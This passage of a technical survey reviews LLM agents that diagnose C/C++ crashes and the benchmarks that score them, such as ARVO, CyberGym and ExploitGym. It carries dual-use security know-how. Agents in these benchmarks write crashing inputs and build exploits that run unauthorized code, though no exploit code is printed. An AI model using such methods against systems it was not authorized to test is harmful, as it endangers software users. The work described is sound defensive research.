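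Explanations are harder to compare. Two of the researchers read the reports on 100 crashes and found a complete root cause in 46 of the single-prompt reports and 58 of the agent's. The other reports gave only the immediate cause, for example that an object was null, without explaining why. Every report from both versions correctly named the method where the crash occurred. When a language model graded the reports on all 492 crashes by the same criteria, the agent led by only 35.2% to 34.4%. The loop may produce better explanations, but with this small model and these crashes the gain was modest at best.

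### Diagnosis from a crash dump alone

An agent cannot run experiments on a crash that nobody can reproduce. This is common with SAP HANA, a database with more than 35 million lines of code, mostly C and C++. The data that triggered a crash may belong to a client, so developers often have only a crash dump, a file that records the state of the program when it failed. In *Finding the Needle in the Crash Stack* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025), the median dump is about 3.1 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. That is 24 times what GPT-4o, the model in the study, can take in.

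The AutoCrashFL agent reads the crash dump through tools. One returns the signal that ended the program and the address involved, and another returns the stack traces. A third shows a given source line with ten lines on either side, and a fourth finds where the code defines a name. The agent explains the crash and then lists the files it suspects. It does this ten times for each crash. Each run splits one point equally among the files it lists, and the files are ranked by their total points.

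Kang and colleagues tested the agent on 454 crashes that SAP's developers had already fixed. A ranking counted as correct if it contained any file that the fix had changed, and fixes changed more than four files on average. The baselines list the files in the stack trace from the top down. The better baseline starts with the traces of exceptions that were still pending when the program crashed.

| Ranking | Average number of files | Right file first | In top 3 | In top 10 |
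|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stack trace order | 14.8 | 49 (11%) | 142 (31%) | 255 (56%) |
| Pending exceptions first | 16.5 | 75 (17%) | 196 (43%) | 295 (65%) |
| AutoCrashFL | 3.8 | 134 (30%) | 227 (50%) | 255 (56%) |
| AutoCrashFL, then the remaining files from the baseline above it | 16.5 | 134 (30%) | 235 (52%) | 308 (68%) |

AutoCrashFL is clearly better than the simple baseline for a developer who will open only one file, but worse for one who will open ten, because its lists are so short. Appending the baseline's files to those lists makes up the difference.

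Few of these crashes resemble the header bug. In 289 of them the program aborted itself, often after a failed internal check, and in 118 it dereferenced a null pointer. Only 43 were segmentation faults at other addresses, where Kang and colleagues expect to find buffer overflows and dangling pointers. AutoCrashFL ranked the right file first for 13 of those 43 and the baselines did so for nine, a difference too small to show that AutoCrashFL is better on such crashes.

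The voting also yields a confidence score, which is the top file's points divided by the number of runs. The top file was right 38.3% of the time when the score was above 0.66, compared with 18.2% when it was 0.33 or lower. Agreement between runs is therefore somewhat informative, but the scores are far too high to read as probabilities. Kang and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. AutoCrashFL scored 0.357, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Rescaling the scores reduced this to 0.199, only slightly better than the 0.208 from giving every crash the overall success rate of 29.5%.

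The logs may explain why the agent rarely got far from the stack trace. It made an average of 3.1 tool calls per run, out of 25 allowed. Its attempts to look up a definition failed 313 times (40%), usually because the name it asked about was not on the line it gave. It also asked for 30 files that appeared neither in the repository nor in the stack trace. AutoCrashFL ranked the right file first for 134 crashes with the lookup tool and 135 without it. The tool helped in eight cases by leading the agent to a faulty file that the stack trace did not mention, but the agent never ranked that file first.

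### More evidence from the running program

When a crash does reproduce, an agent can use the debugger and the sanitizer directly. T2L-Agent, which Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) present in *From Trace to Line*, divides the work between a planner agent and an executor agent. The planner splits the source code into chunks of roughly one function each and runs the program under ASan and a debugger. It can also insert print statements and rebuild the program. The executor reads the combined evidence and proposes a ranked list of suspicious lines.

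Two additions make the search more thorough. In refinement, the model makes another pass with the code it flagged back in its context. In "divergence tracing", the model follows several lines of reasoning from the same evidence, and the system merges their candidates.

Xi and colleagues tested T2L-Agent on T2L-ARVO, a set of 50 reproducible bugs from open-source projects, with a budget of one dollar per bug. A bug counted as detected if the agent flagged the right chunk of code, and as localized if it named the exact lines the fix changed.

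| Model | Basic version: detection | Basic version: localization | With divergence tracing: detection | With divergence tracing: localization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 44.3% | 41.7% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.0% | 38.5% | 52.0% | 49.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.9% | 30.5% | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 37.4% | 5.9% | 51.2% | 54.8% |

The headline results, 58.0% detection and 54.8% localization, came from different models. For comparison, Xi and colleagues rebuilt two earlier agent designs, AgentFL and AutoFL, to work from crash evidence. With GPT-5, these localized 29.8% and 27.0% of the lines, while the basic T2L-Agent localized 41.7%. AutoCrashFL also derives from AutoFL, but its SAP HANA results are not comparable with these figures because it only had to name the right file.

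The higher localization scores warrant caution because they measure the share of the fix's lines that the agent named, with no deduction for wrong guesses. Merging candidates from several lines of reasoning makes the list longer, which can raise the score but not lower it. This may account for part of Qwen3 Next's jump from 5.9% to 54.8%.

More seriously, the answer may leak into the run. T2L-Agent's tools read the developers' fix and compare the model's guesses with it while the agent is working. Xi and colleagues describe the planner as using "success indicators" to decide whether to continue. If those include the comparison with the fix, the agent can tell when it has found the right lines, which it couldn't do for a new bug that has no fix yet.

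Xi and colleagues also removed the part of the system that collects and analyses crash evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 0.0% on both measures. Two of their example projects contain 5,441 and 18,678 chunks of code, so it isn't surprising that the models found nothing without a crash report. The result confirms that the agent needs runtime evidence, but not that the evidence has to be gathered in this particular way.

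More reasoning did not help either. GPT-5 localized 41.6% of the lines at medium reasoning and 36.1% at high. Xi and colleagues think the model explores too much and commits too late. The one-dollar limit is another possible explanation, because longer reasoning leaves less money for tool calls.

### Many crashes instead of one

The agents described so far start from a single failing run. Kumushi, built by Wang and colleagues, first spends 12 hours fuzzing from the original input and keeps the variants that still crash the program. AURORA uses the same idea to find neighbouring inputs, but Kumushi does not compare crashing runs with clean ones. It records every function that each crashing variant executes and adds the functions in the sanitizer's stack traces. It also adds functions that static analysis connects to the crash, such as those that call a function in the trace or write a variable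 that the crashing line reads.

For the header bug, `parse_header` would qualify twice over. It runs in every variant, and it writes `file_len`, which line 13 reads.

Real programs produce far too many candidates this way, so Kumushi scores them and gives the model only the best 20, with their source code. The score favours functions with independent kinds of evidence against them. Each kind contributes a strength s between 0 and 1, and the total is

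```text
score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × ...
```

In a use-after-free example, Kumushi gives a score of 0.85 to a function that appears only in the crash trace. A function linked only to the block's allocation and release can score at most 0.95, however many links it has, because Kumushi caps them as a single kind of evidence. A function with both kinds can reach 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. The weights depend on the type of bug. For a use after free, the trace of the call that freed the block has the most weight.

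Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi with Codex on 178 bugs in 30 C and C++ projects. Both used GPT-5.2 (December 2025), a newer model than those in the AutoCrashFL and T2L-Agent tests. They scored only the patches, so they did not measure the accuracy of the localization method separately. About 85% of Kumushi's patches and 86% of Codex's passed every automatic test. Human raters judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's passing patches repaired the root cause, compared with 77.8% of Codex's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The raters preferred Kumushi's patch significantly more often when they compared the two on the same bug.

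The ranked list probably helped, but Kumushi's prompt also contained guidelines on what makes a good fix and Codex's did not, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex, not counting the 12 hours of fuzzing.

A fixed list of evidence can miss the cause of a crash, as in one of Kumushi's failures. A one-line script crashed mruby when the interpreter read past the end of a small table. The fault was in mruby's compiler, which translates scripts into bytecode, the instructions that the interpreter runs. The compiler had set the destination of a jump and then replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one, so the jump landed in the middle of an instruction and the interpreter read a data byte as an instruction.

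No data flow connected the crash to the compiler, and the compiler's functions ran in every trace, so neither kind of evidence singled out the faulty function. Kumushi added a check at the crash site. No scaffold had supplied a disassembler for mruby's bytecode, but Codex wrote one, found that the jump was off by one byte, and traced the error to a missing condition in the compiler. An agent that can write and run code can sometimes build the tool it needs to diagnose a bug, but only if it comes up with the idea.

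### Checking the diagnosis

An agent may not be the best at finding errors in its own explanation of a crash. RAPTOR, an open-source set of agents for security research, uses a separate agent to criticize the explanation. RAPTOR first reproduces the crash in an ASan build and collects a function-call trace, coverage data and an rr recording. An analyst agent then writes a hypothesis as a chain of steps. Each step must include a source location, the debugger commands and their actual output.

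RAPTOR's checker first applies mechanical tests, rejecting any hypothesis that has fewer than three blocks of debugger output, has fewer than five distinct memory addresses, or uses words such as "likely" and "probably". If the hypothesis passes these tests, the checker compares it with the evidence. The value at the end of each step must match the value at the start of the next, and every function and line in the chain must appear in the trace or the coverage data. If the checker rejects a hypothesis, the analyst receives a written rebuttal and tries again, for up to three rounds. Once a hypothesis passes both stages, RAPTOR waits for a person to review it before any agent writes a patch.

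These rules should catch invented values and explanations that rely on code that never ran. They are less suited to catching an analysis that stops too early. RAPTOR requires a chain from the allocation of the memory to the faulty access. For the header bug, that chain runs from line 12 to line 13, and real debugger output would support every step. But the chain leaves out the truncation on line 8, which happens before the allocation. The ban on "probably" also forces an analyst to leave out honest doubts.

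When an agent blames a library for a crash that its own harness caused, the library's maintainers receive a false bug report. The libaom crash came from such a harness, which gave an image less memory than its declared format required. Lyu and colleagues' FuzzAgent handles these cases by inspecting the objects in the running program, where it could find an image marked as full resolution whose colour data occupies a quarter of the necessary space. It then looks for the rule that this state breaks. In this case the rule is in the definition of the image formats and appears in neither the stack trace nor the summary of the encoding function.

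Lyu and colleagues ran FuzzAgent on 20 C and C++ libraries. It reported 128 crashes as library bugs, of which 102 were genuine and 26 were false alarms. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102. PromeFuzz, the earlier tool that had misjudged the libaom crash, was tested in the same evaluation, and only 0.32% of its reports were genuine. These figures cover only reported crashes. If an agent mistakes a real library bug for an error in its harness, it rewrites the harness and files no report, so the bug is not counted.

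## Collections of reproducible crashes and how localization is scored

To check an agent's diagnosis, researchers need crashes that they can still reproduce and whose causes are already known. Their main public source is OSS-Fuzz, which Google has run since 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously. It builds more than 1,000 projects with sanitizers, saves inputs that crash them, and reruns those inputs on newer versions. When an input stops crashing the program, OSS-Fuzz marks the bug as fixed.

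An OSS-Fuzz record contains a sanitizer report, a crashing input, the revision of the code that crashed, and a range of later commits (saved changes to the code), one of which should contain the fix. To turn the record into a test item, someone has to recompile the old revision, check that the input still crashes it, and find the commit that stopped the crash. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) automates all three steps.

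### Rebuilding old software

Mei and colleagues started from reports that OSS-Fuzz had labelled as reproducible, verified as fixed, and probably security bugs. After they removed false reports, 8,921 remained.

Compiling the old revision is the hardest step because of dependency drift: the libraries, compilers and download addresses that a project relies on have changed in the meantime. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, draws on 15 separate components. OSS-Fuzz's own reproducer restores the old revision of ImageMagick but combines it with current versions of the components, which often no longer fit. ARVO restores the components to matching versions as well, and it replaces dead download addresses. Mei and colleagues compared the two tools on 100 random issues:

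| Components in the project | Issues | Reproduced by OSS-Fuzz's tool | Reproduced by ARVO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2–4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5–10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| More than 10 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 81 |

Without version control for the components, ARVO's total fell from 81 to 46. The simpler tool reproduced nothing from projects with five or more components, so a benchmark built with it would contain almost no bugs that cross from one library into another.

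The first version of the *ARVO* dataset (2024) had more than 5,000 vulnerabilities from over 250 projects. The 2026 version has 6,138 from 311 projects, or 69% of the 8,921 candidates. The rate in Mei and colleagues' sample was 81%, and they attribute the difference mainly to computing time, since some projects take hours to compile and the search for a fix compiles them repeatedly. Each entry comes with two container images (packaged environments with everything the program needs to run), one for the vulnerable version and one for the fixed version. A single command reruns the crash.

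The images preserve a finished build, but rebuilding one from scratch may cause drift again. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, identify this problem in ARVO and try to avoid it in their benchmark by fixing the operating system, every package and every library to the versions from the date of the original experiment.

ARVO leaves out bugs that crash only on some runs, such as most race conditions, and bugs that never crash. Mei and colleagues didn't require the reproduced crash to match the original in type and address, so some entries may contain a different crash from the one OSS-Fuzz reported.

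### Finding the commit that fixed the bug

OSS-Fuzz usually checks once a day whether a bug is gone, so it can only narrow the fix to a range of commits. For one ImageMagick bug, the range held 14 commits that touched 83 files, and the last commit only updated the change log. ARVO searches the range by bisection, building a commit near the middle and running the crashing input. If the program still crashes, the fix must come later; if not, the fix is that commit or an earlier one. ARVO then repeats the test on the remaining commits, so a range of 14 takes about four builds.

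Localization is usually scored against the fix, and OSS-Fuzz sometimes records the wrong commit as the fix. In libheif, an image library, a `memcpy` copied two bytes per pixel for the transparency channel even when the image stored only one, and overflowed a heap buffer. OSS-Fuzz recorded the bug as fixed by a commit that only edited the README file. ARVO kept testing later commits and found the real fix, made nearly two years later. Mei and colleagues found more than 300 other bugs that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed but whose inputs still crashed the newest version.

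Mei and colleagues checked the fixes identified by ARVO against the Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV), which also lists fixes for OSS-Fuzz bugs. For the 2,219 bugs in both sources, the listed commits were the same in two thirds of cases, partly matched in an eighth and differed in the rest. The researchers inspected 100 bugs from each group by hand and judged ARVO's commit correct for 97, 93 and 63 of them. Weighted by group size, ARVO's accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 82.9% for OSV. But the shared bugs come from simpler projects, with 0.83 dependencies on average compared with 4.05 across ARVO, so accuracy for the whole collection may be lower.

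Most of the wrong answers are commits that stop the crash without repairing the bug. For example, a change to the fuzzing harness can make the faulty code unreachable. Bisection can't distinguish such a commit from a repair because it only tests whether the input still crashes the program.

### What CyberGym gives the agent

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built the best-known benchmark on these records. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, of which 1,368 come from ARVO and 139 are newer OSS-Fuzz bugs. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version, and four levels determine how much help it gets:

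| Level | Material supplied |
|---|---|
| 0 | Source code of the vulnerable version |
| 1 | The same, plus a short description of the bug |
| 2 | The same, plus the program's output on a known crashing input, including the stack trace |
| 3 | The same, plus the developers' patch and the source code of the fixed version |

Level 1, the standard setting, uses descriptions based on the messages that developers attached to their fixes. GPT-4.1 discarded messages that contained too little information or covered several bugs, and rephrased the rest. In one example, the description names the faulty function in an image reader and says that the bug appears when a certain part of the file is shorter than five bytes. The agent found the function with a text search, built a small file and triggered the overflow on its second attempt.

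CyberGym nearly reverses triage, because the agent receives much of the diagnosis and has to produce the crash. For the header bug, an agent given the description "`parse_header` truncates lengths above 65,535" would only have to write a long file. A high score at level 1 shows that a model can follow an explanation through a large codebase and construct an input that triggers the bug, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have worked out the explanation itself.

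Comparing success across the levels shows how much each kind of evidence helps. With GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, the agent solved 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Wang, Shi and colleagues report that the stack trace and the patch each raised success well above that. The trace may help because the agent has to search less. It ran an average of 30.1 commands per task to list or search files at level 1 and 22.1 at level 2. The average rose to 27.2 at level 3, where the agent had two copies of the source code to look through.

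A patch is useful even in compiled form. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gives agents programs without their source code. When the agent also received the patched program, it produced a crashing input in 90.0% of tasks, up from 55.0%. Written descriptions helped less consistently, raising the rate for one agent from 64.0% to 70.0% and lowering it for another from 90.0% to 86.0%.

The early CyberGym scores are out of date. In 2025 the best configuration, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, scored 22.0% on a 300-task subset at level 1. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security vendor depthfirst, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model scored 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Most developers still publish only level 1 results, perhaps because they share the view in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026)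 that level 1 is the most realistic setting, since levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. In triage, however, the analyst starts from the crash output, so providing it leaks nothing.

### Deciding whether an input triggers the right bug

An agent may crash the program through a bug other than the target, so a benchmark needs a rule for which crashes count. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 bugs from 29 projects and requires the same sanitizer error at the expected location.

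Both rules can fail on the header bug. Suppose the program had a second function that also passed a wrong length to `read_body`. An input that triggered this second mistake would overflow the buffer at the same `memcpy`, and SEC-bench's rule would accept it. CyberGym's rule would reject it if the patch fixed only `parse_header`, but would accept it if the developers had fixed both mistakes in one commit. If the patch were incomplete, a correct input might still crash the patched version, and CyberGym's rule would reject it.

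Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, measured how often an accepted input triggers a defect other than the intended one. They examined the accepted inputs from a run in which the model GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks at level 1. They concluded that 89 inputs triggered a different defect and found insufficient evidence to decide on another ten. Counting those 99 as failures lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Ding and Wu caution that these judgements still need independent validation.

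*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) drops the patched version so that scores don't depend on patch quality. An agent earns credit for every distinct crash, identified by its error type and up to three function names from the stack trace. Like stack hashing, this method can count one bug several times.

### Benchmarks for diagnosis, repair and exploitation

Of the benchmarks derived from ARVO, only T2L-ARVO scores localization directly. Xi and colleagues built it to test their T2L-Agent. They sorted 4,993 ARVO entries into five crash families and took ten bugs from each, and experts checked that every case was reproducible and moderately difficult. Buffer overflows make up 49.9% of the ARVO entries, uninitialized reads 35.4%, lifetime errors such as use after free 11.5%, type and parameter errors 2.9%, and system and runtime errors 0.3%. That last family has only 15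 entries, and T2L-ARVO uses ten of them. Because T2L-ARVO weights the families equally, an average over its 50 cases doesn't describe the typical ARVO crash.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the CyberGym approach to repair. It uses 920 bugs from 139 projects to test whether an agent can find a bug, trigger it and write a patch.

ExploitGym, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), starts from a crash, as triage does. The agent receives the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, and must turn the crash into an exploit that runs code without authorization. The benchmark withholds the patch by default. It has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs in 161 projects, 185 from V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 from the Linux kernel.

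Most of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym come from CyberGym. Wang, Schiller and colleagues added bugs from the same projects that people had found by other means, such as reading the code. These bugs had no crashing inputs, so Claude Opus 4.6 generated some and the researchers checked them by hand. They also rebuilt every program without sanitizers, because a sanitizer stops the program at the first bad access, before the bug can be exploited. A bug like the header bug would therefore show up in ExploitGym as a late failure inside `free`.

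ExploitGym grades the exploit rather than the diagnosis. An attempt succeeds if the agent retrieves a secret that only unauthorized code could read, and if a second agent, after reading the whole run, concludes that the exploit used the supplied bug. The strongest model in the original tests succeeded on 157 tasks, but the scoring doesn't distinguish agents that misunderstood the bug from those that understood it and got stuck later.

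### Computing a localization score

Most localization scores compare the agent's suspects with the files, functions or lines that the developers' fix changed. With a ranked list, the usual measure is top-k accuracy, the share of crashes for which at least one correct entry is among the first k. Suppose an agent ranks files, functions and lines for four crashes, and the first correct entry appears at these positions:

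| Crash | File | Function | Line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | none |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| D | none | none | none |

On the four crashes, the agent's top-1 accuracy is 50% for files (2 of 4), 25% for functions (1 of 4) and 0% for lines. Its top-3 accuracy is 75% for files, 75% for functions and 25% for lines, and its top-5 accuracy for lines is 50%. The score ranges from 0% to 75% depending on k and on whether files, functions or lines are counted, so a localization rate is hard to interpret unless both are reported.

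Localization scores also depend on how many files a fix changes. On SAP HANA, AutoCrashFL could score by naming any one of the files in a fix, and fixes averaged more than four files. In ARVO, 63% of the patches change a single file, so an agent has fewer possible correct answers.

Top-k accuracy doesn't measure how much of the fix the agent found. T2L-ARVO instead measures the share of the changed lines that the agent named. If a fix changes four lines and an agent names two of them and no others, it scores 50%. A second agent that names 20 lines, including three of the four, scores 75%. But precision, the share of named lines that are correct, is 100% for the first agent and 15% for the second, so a developer would probably prefer the first agent's list.

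When a benchmark pools the lines from all its bugs, large patches can also dominate the result. The median CyberGym patch edits seven lines, while the largest edits 3,456. Computing the share for each bug and then averaging the shares avoids this.

Localization scores also need a baseline, and ARVO's patches provide one at the function level. After removing duplicates, Mei and colleagues found that 53.68% of the patches change a function in the sanitizer's stack trace. Of those patches, 37.46% change the function at the top. A trivial tool that always named the top function would therefore be right for about 20% of the bugs, and one that named the top three would be right for at most 51%. The remaining 46% of patches change no function in the stack trace, so copying from it can't succeed. The header bug would be one of these cases if the developers repaired `parse_header`.

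### Why the patched line is an imperfect answer key

The developers' patch shows where they chose to intervene, which may not be where the error is. The header bug has at least four fixes that stop the crash. Agent A diagnoses it correctly and lists line 8 first, the truncation in `parse_header`. Agent B stops at the crash site and lists line 13 first, the `memcpy` in `read_body`. Their top-1 results for the function depend on the fix:

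| Developers' fix | Place | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite line 8 to stop with an error on lengths above 65,535 | `parse_header` | right | wrong |
| Take the buffer size from `file_len` on line 12 | `read_body` | wrong | right |
| Add a bounds check before the copy | `read_body` | wrong | right |
| Widen `body_len` to 32 bits on line 3 | structure declaration, outside any function | wrong | wrong |

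The correct diagnosis scores higher only with the first fix. Widening the variable is arguably the best repair, but it gives neither agent credit because the changed line isn't in a function. The bounds check is a problem for line scores because it only adds a line. The vulnerable version therefore has no line for the agent to match, and the scorer has to accept a neighbouring line or drop the bug. File scores avoid these problems because every fix is in the same file, but they give both agents the same score.

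Several studies have measured how often the answer key is wrong. ARVO's accuracy is 89.4%, so about one in ten of its recorded fixes is wrong, mostly because the commit hid the crash without repairing the bug. In CyberGym, Ding and Wu compared each task's description and patch with the crash report. For 110 of the 1,507 tasks (7.3%), the description and patch both pointed to a different defect from the one in the report, so an agent that diagnosed the crash correctly would lose points.

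Developers also write patches that repair only part of a bug. While testing agents on CyberGym, Wang, Shi and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed the patched versions. They compared those crashes with the original ones and identified 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects. GDAL, a library for map data, had not supplied all the error-handling functions that an image library expected, so a corrupted image could trigger a call to a missing one. The maintainers needed three commits to fix this, and an agent could still cause the crash after the first. The 18 cases are about 1.2% of the tasks, but this is a minimum, since an incomplete patch was found only if an agent happened to produce an input that still crashed the program.

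These checks would probably all accept a bounds check in `read_body`, even though it leaves the truncation in place. The figures don't measure how many accepted fixes leave a similar error.

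## Which crashes are hard to diagnose

A crash seems likely to be hard to diagnose when its root cause is far from the crash site. Testing this requires measuring that distance, and researchers use several measures that can give conflicting results for the same bug.

### Measuring the distance from crash to cause

The simplest measure of difficulty is how far down the stack trace the faulty function appears. In the crashes studied in *DeepAnalyze* (2021), it was usually near the top, though in 5% of cases it was in the bottom half. In one example it came third, below two harmless logging functions. But a function that returned before the crash has no position in the trace, and according to *Locating Crashing Faults based on Crash Stack Traces* (2014), many faulty functions have returned by then.

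Call depth also covers functions outside the stack trace. *Better Debugging* (2024) defines it as the smallest number of calls needed to reach a function from any function in the trace. A function in the trace has depth 0. A function has depth 1 if a function in the trace called it and it has since returned. Other measures count the files between the crash site and the root cause, or the instructions that run between the error and the failure. The instruction count can be very large, as in AURORA's `screen` example, where it is 28 million.

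The table below gives the measures for the header bug, assuming that `main` calls all three functions. The last row counts source lines because the number of instructions depends on the compiler and libraries.

| Measure | ASan build | Ordinary build |
|---|---|---|
| Position of `parse_header` in the stack trace | not in the trace | not in the trace |
| Call depth of `parse_header` | 1 | 1 |
| File boundaries crossed | 0 | 0 from `close_file`, 1 from inside glibc |
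| Lines of the listing that run after line 8 | 2 (12 and 13) | 5 (12, 13, 14, 18 and 19), plus whatever `main` does in between |

The sanitizer barely changes the first three rows, but it makes the bug much easier to diagnose. With ASan, the analyst sees two lengths on adjacent lines that should match, one of which comes directly from line 8. Without it, the analyst sees a damaged size field in front of `names`. Nothing in the source code connects `names` to `body_len`, and the overflow linked them only because one block happened to follow the other in memory. Distance measured in calls or files doesn't reflect that link.

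How often the cause is missing from the trace depends on what researchers count. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Firefox in which about 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack, slightly more than the 54% in ARVO. For SAP HANA, Kang and colleagues found that an average of 37% of the files changed by the fix appeared in the trace. *Anchor* (2020) studied 500 crashed Android apps, and in 18% of them, none of the developer's methods in the trace contained the fault. The share rose to 37% when the researchers counted each group of crashes with identical framework traces once. Both Android figures include crashes that the app's code did not cause.

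Searching further from the trace finds more of these faults, but the number of functions to check grows quickly. In the 2014 study, about 55,000 functions were within ten calls of the crash traces.

### What the crash report contains for each kind of bug

For a heap overflow, an ASan report usually includes the size of the buffer and the line that allocated it, so the analyst can start by asking why the size was wrong. ASan reports nothing if the overflow stays within one record. If a wildly wrong index lands in the redzone of an unrelated block, the report describes that block instead of the one the program meant to access.

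The crash report for a use after free contains three stack traces, which show where the block was allocated, where it was freed and where it was accessed afterward. Suppose `main` read `body` after `close_file` had freed it. The traces would include `main`, `close_file` and `read_body`, so every function involved would have a call depth of 0. The analyst would still have to decide whether `main` reads too late or `close_file` frees too early. That depends on which function is supposed to own the block, which the crash report doesn't show.

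Null pointer bugs are easier to diagnose. The program fails as soon as it uses a null pointer, so the top of the crash trace shows where the bad access happened, though not where the null came from. Wang and colleagues' Kumushi gives the crash trace the most weight for these bugs.

Uninitialized values are more likely to be detected far from their origin. MemorySanitizer lets a program copy such a value and stops the program only when the value affects its behavior, for example by determining which branch it takes. By then the value may have passed through many functions. An optional setting adds the memory's allocation site to the report, but the missing write should have happened somewhere else.

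With type confusion, the program may treat an ordinary number as an address and crash on it, as in the mruby bug that took an expert several days. Compiler bugs can be even harder to diagnose. In the mruby bug that Kumushi failed to repair, the faulty compiler function had finished before the script began to run.

With races, the evidence also changes from run to run. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,340 agent-written patches for Linux kernel crashes by running the crashing input 25 times on each patched kernel. For 285 of the patches (5.3%), the first crash came after the fifth run. The agent's own test tool stopped at five runs, so it could report such a crash as resolved. The benchmark had already excluded crashes that didn't reproduce reliably within five attempts, which probably removed many of the hardest races.

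### Success rates by type of crash

The only breakdown of line-level localization by memory-safety class comes from T2L-ARVO, which has ten bugs in each of five families. Xi and colleagues report the percentage of the fix's lines that their agent named:

| Crash family | GPT-5, basic | GPT-4.1, basic | Claude Sonnet 4, basic | GPT-5, divergence tracing | GPT-4.1, divergence tracing | Claude Sonnet 4, divergence tracing |
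|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Buffer overflow | 53.8 | 36.5 | 50.6 | 56.8 | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Uninitialized read | 35.5 | 46.4 | 36.1 | 53.4 | 57.3 | 39.8 |
| Lifetime error | 55.9 | 46.1 | 31.6 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Type or parameter error | 39.4 | 29.9 | 46.1 | 46.7 | 37.1 | 57.6 |
| System or runtime error | 10.0 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 28.7 | 20.1 | 10.6 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that overflows and lifetime errors are easier to diagnose because they leave concrete runtime evidence. GPT-5's basic results fit that explanation, but GPT-4.1 did better on uninitialized reads than on overflows. With divergence tracing, each of the three models did best on a different bug family. The only consistent pattern is that every model did worst on system and runtime errors, whose traces contain little information.

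Ten bugs are too few to support further conclusions. Completely solving one more bug raises a family's score by about ten points, so most gaps in the table amount to one or two bugs. Even the difference between five successes out of ten and one out of ten would not be statistically significant (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test).

The accompanying detection scores are less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 reportedly found the right chunk of code for 1.3% of lifetime errors but the exact lines for 31.6%. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because the right line is always in the right chunk, so some of these values are probably in the wrong columns.

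SAP HANA offers larger groups but coarser ones, based on the signal that ended the program. The numbers show how often each method ranked a correct file first:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Stack trace order | Pending exceptions first | AutoCrashFL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Program aborted itself | 289 | 6 (2%) | 33 (11%) | 82 (28%) |
| Null pointer | 118 | 33 (28%) | 32 (27%) | 38 (32%) |
| Other segmentation fault | 43 | 9 (21%) | 9 (21%) | 13 (30%) |
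| Bus or arithmetic error | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AutoCrashFL's advantage over the baselines is larger for complex bugs, as Kang and colleagues say, but its own success rate stays between 28% and 32% in the three larger groups, while the rate for simple stack order ranges from 2% to 28%. Much of the apparent advantage on aborts arises because the baseline does so poorly on them. When a program aborts itself, the top of the trace shows the code that ended the program, so a method that always picks the top file is nearly certain to fail.

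The group of 43 crashes matters most for memory safety. A 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate on them is about 19% to 45%. That range is too wide to tell whether AutoCrashFL is considerably better or worse on these crashes than on null pointers.

### Does distance itself make a crash hard?

The 2014 study found that a statistical localizer improved significantly when it favoured functions close to the crash trace, which suggests that faults cluster there. Such a tool will do worse on faults in distant functions by design, so its failures are weak evidence of whether distance would hinder an agent that reads the code.

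In Bai and colleagues' data, kernel bugs took longer to repair when the fix was in a different directory from the crash. All of these bugs come from the same codebase, but the two groups may contain different kinds of bugs. Some of the delay may also come from reports going to the wrong maintainers, which wouldn't affect an agent.

A better test keeps the bug the same and removes part of the search. *KGym* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 279 Linux kernel crashes, with and without giving them the files that needed changing. Linux has about 50,000 files, and 235 of the 279 fixes changed only one. The best model stopped two of the crashes without the files and 15 with them. Finding the right file was therefore an obstacle for models of that generation, but even with the files, the best model failed to stop 264 crashes.

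Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 534 newer kernel crashes. They ran Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives a model a command line. Without help, 75.0% of the agent's patches stopped the crash and 15.3% also matched the developers' fix, according to a second model that compared the two. When the agent received the right files, 69.4% stopped the crash and 17.2% matched, a gain of about ten matching patches per run.

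This comparison holds the code size, the bug and the crash report fixed, so it is close to the right test for this question. It suggests that finding the file was no longer the main difficulty, but the agent still had to find the function and line within it. The judge also required a fix to have the same structure and logic as the developers' fix, so a correct fix of a different kind would count as a failure.

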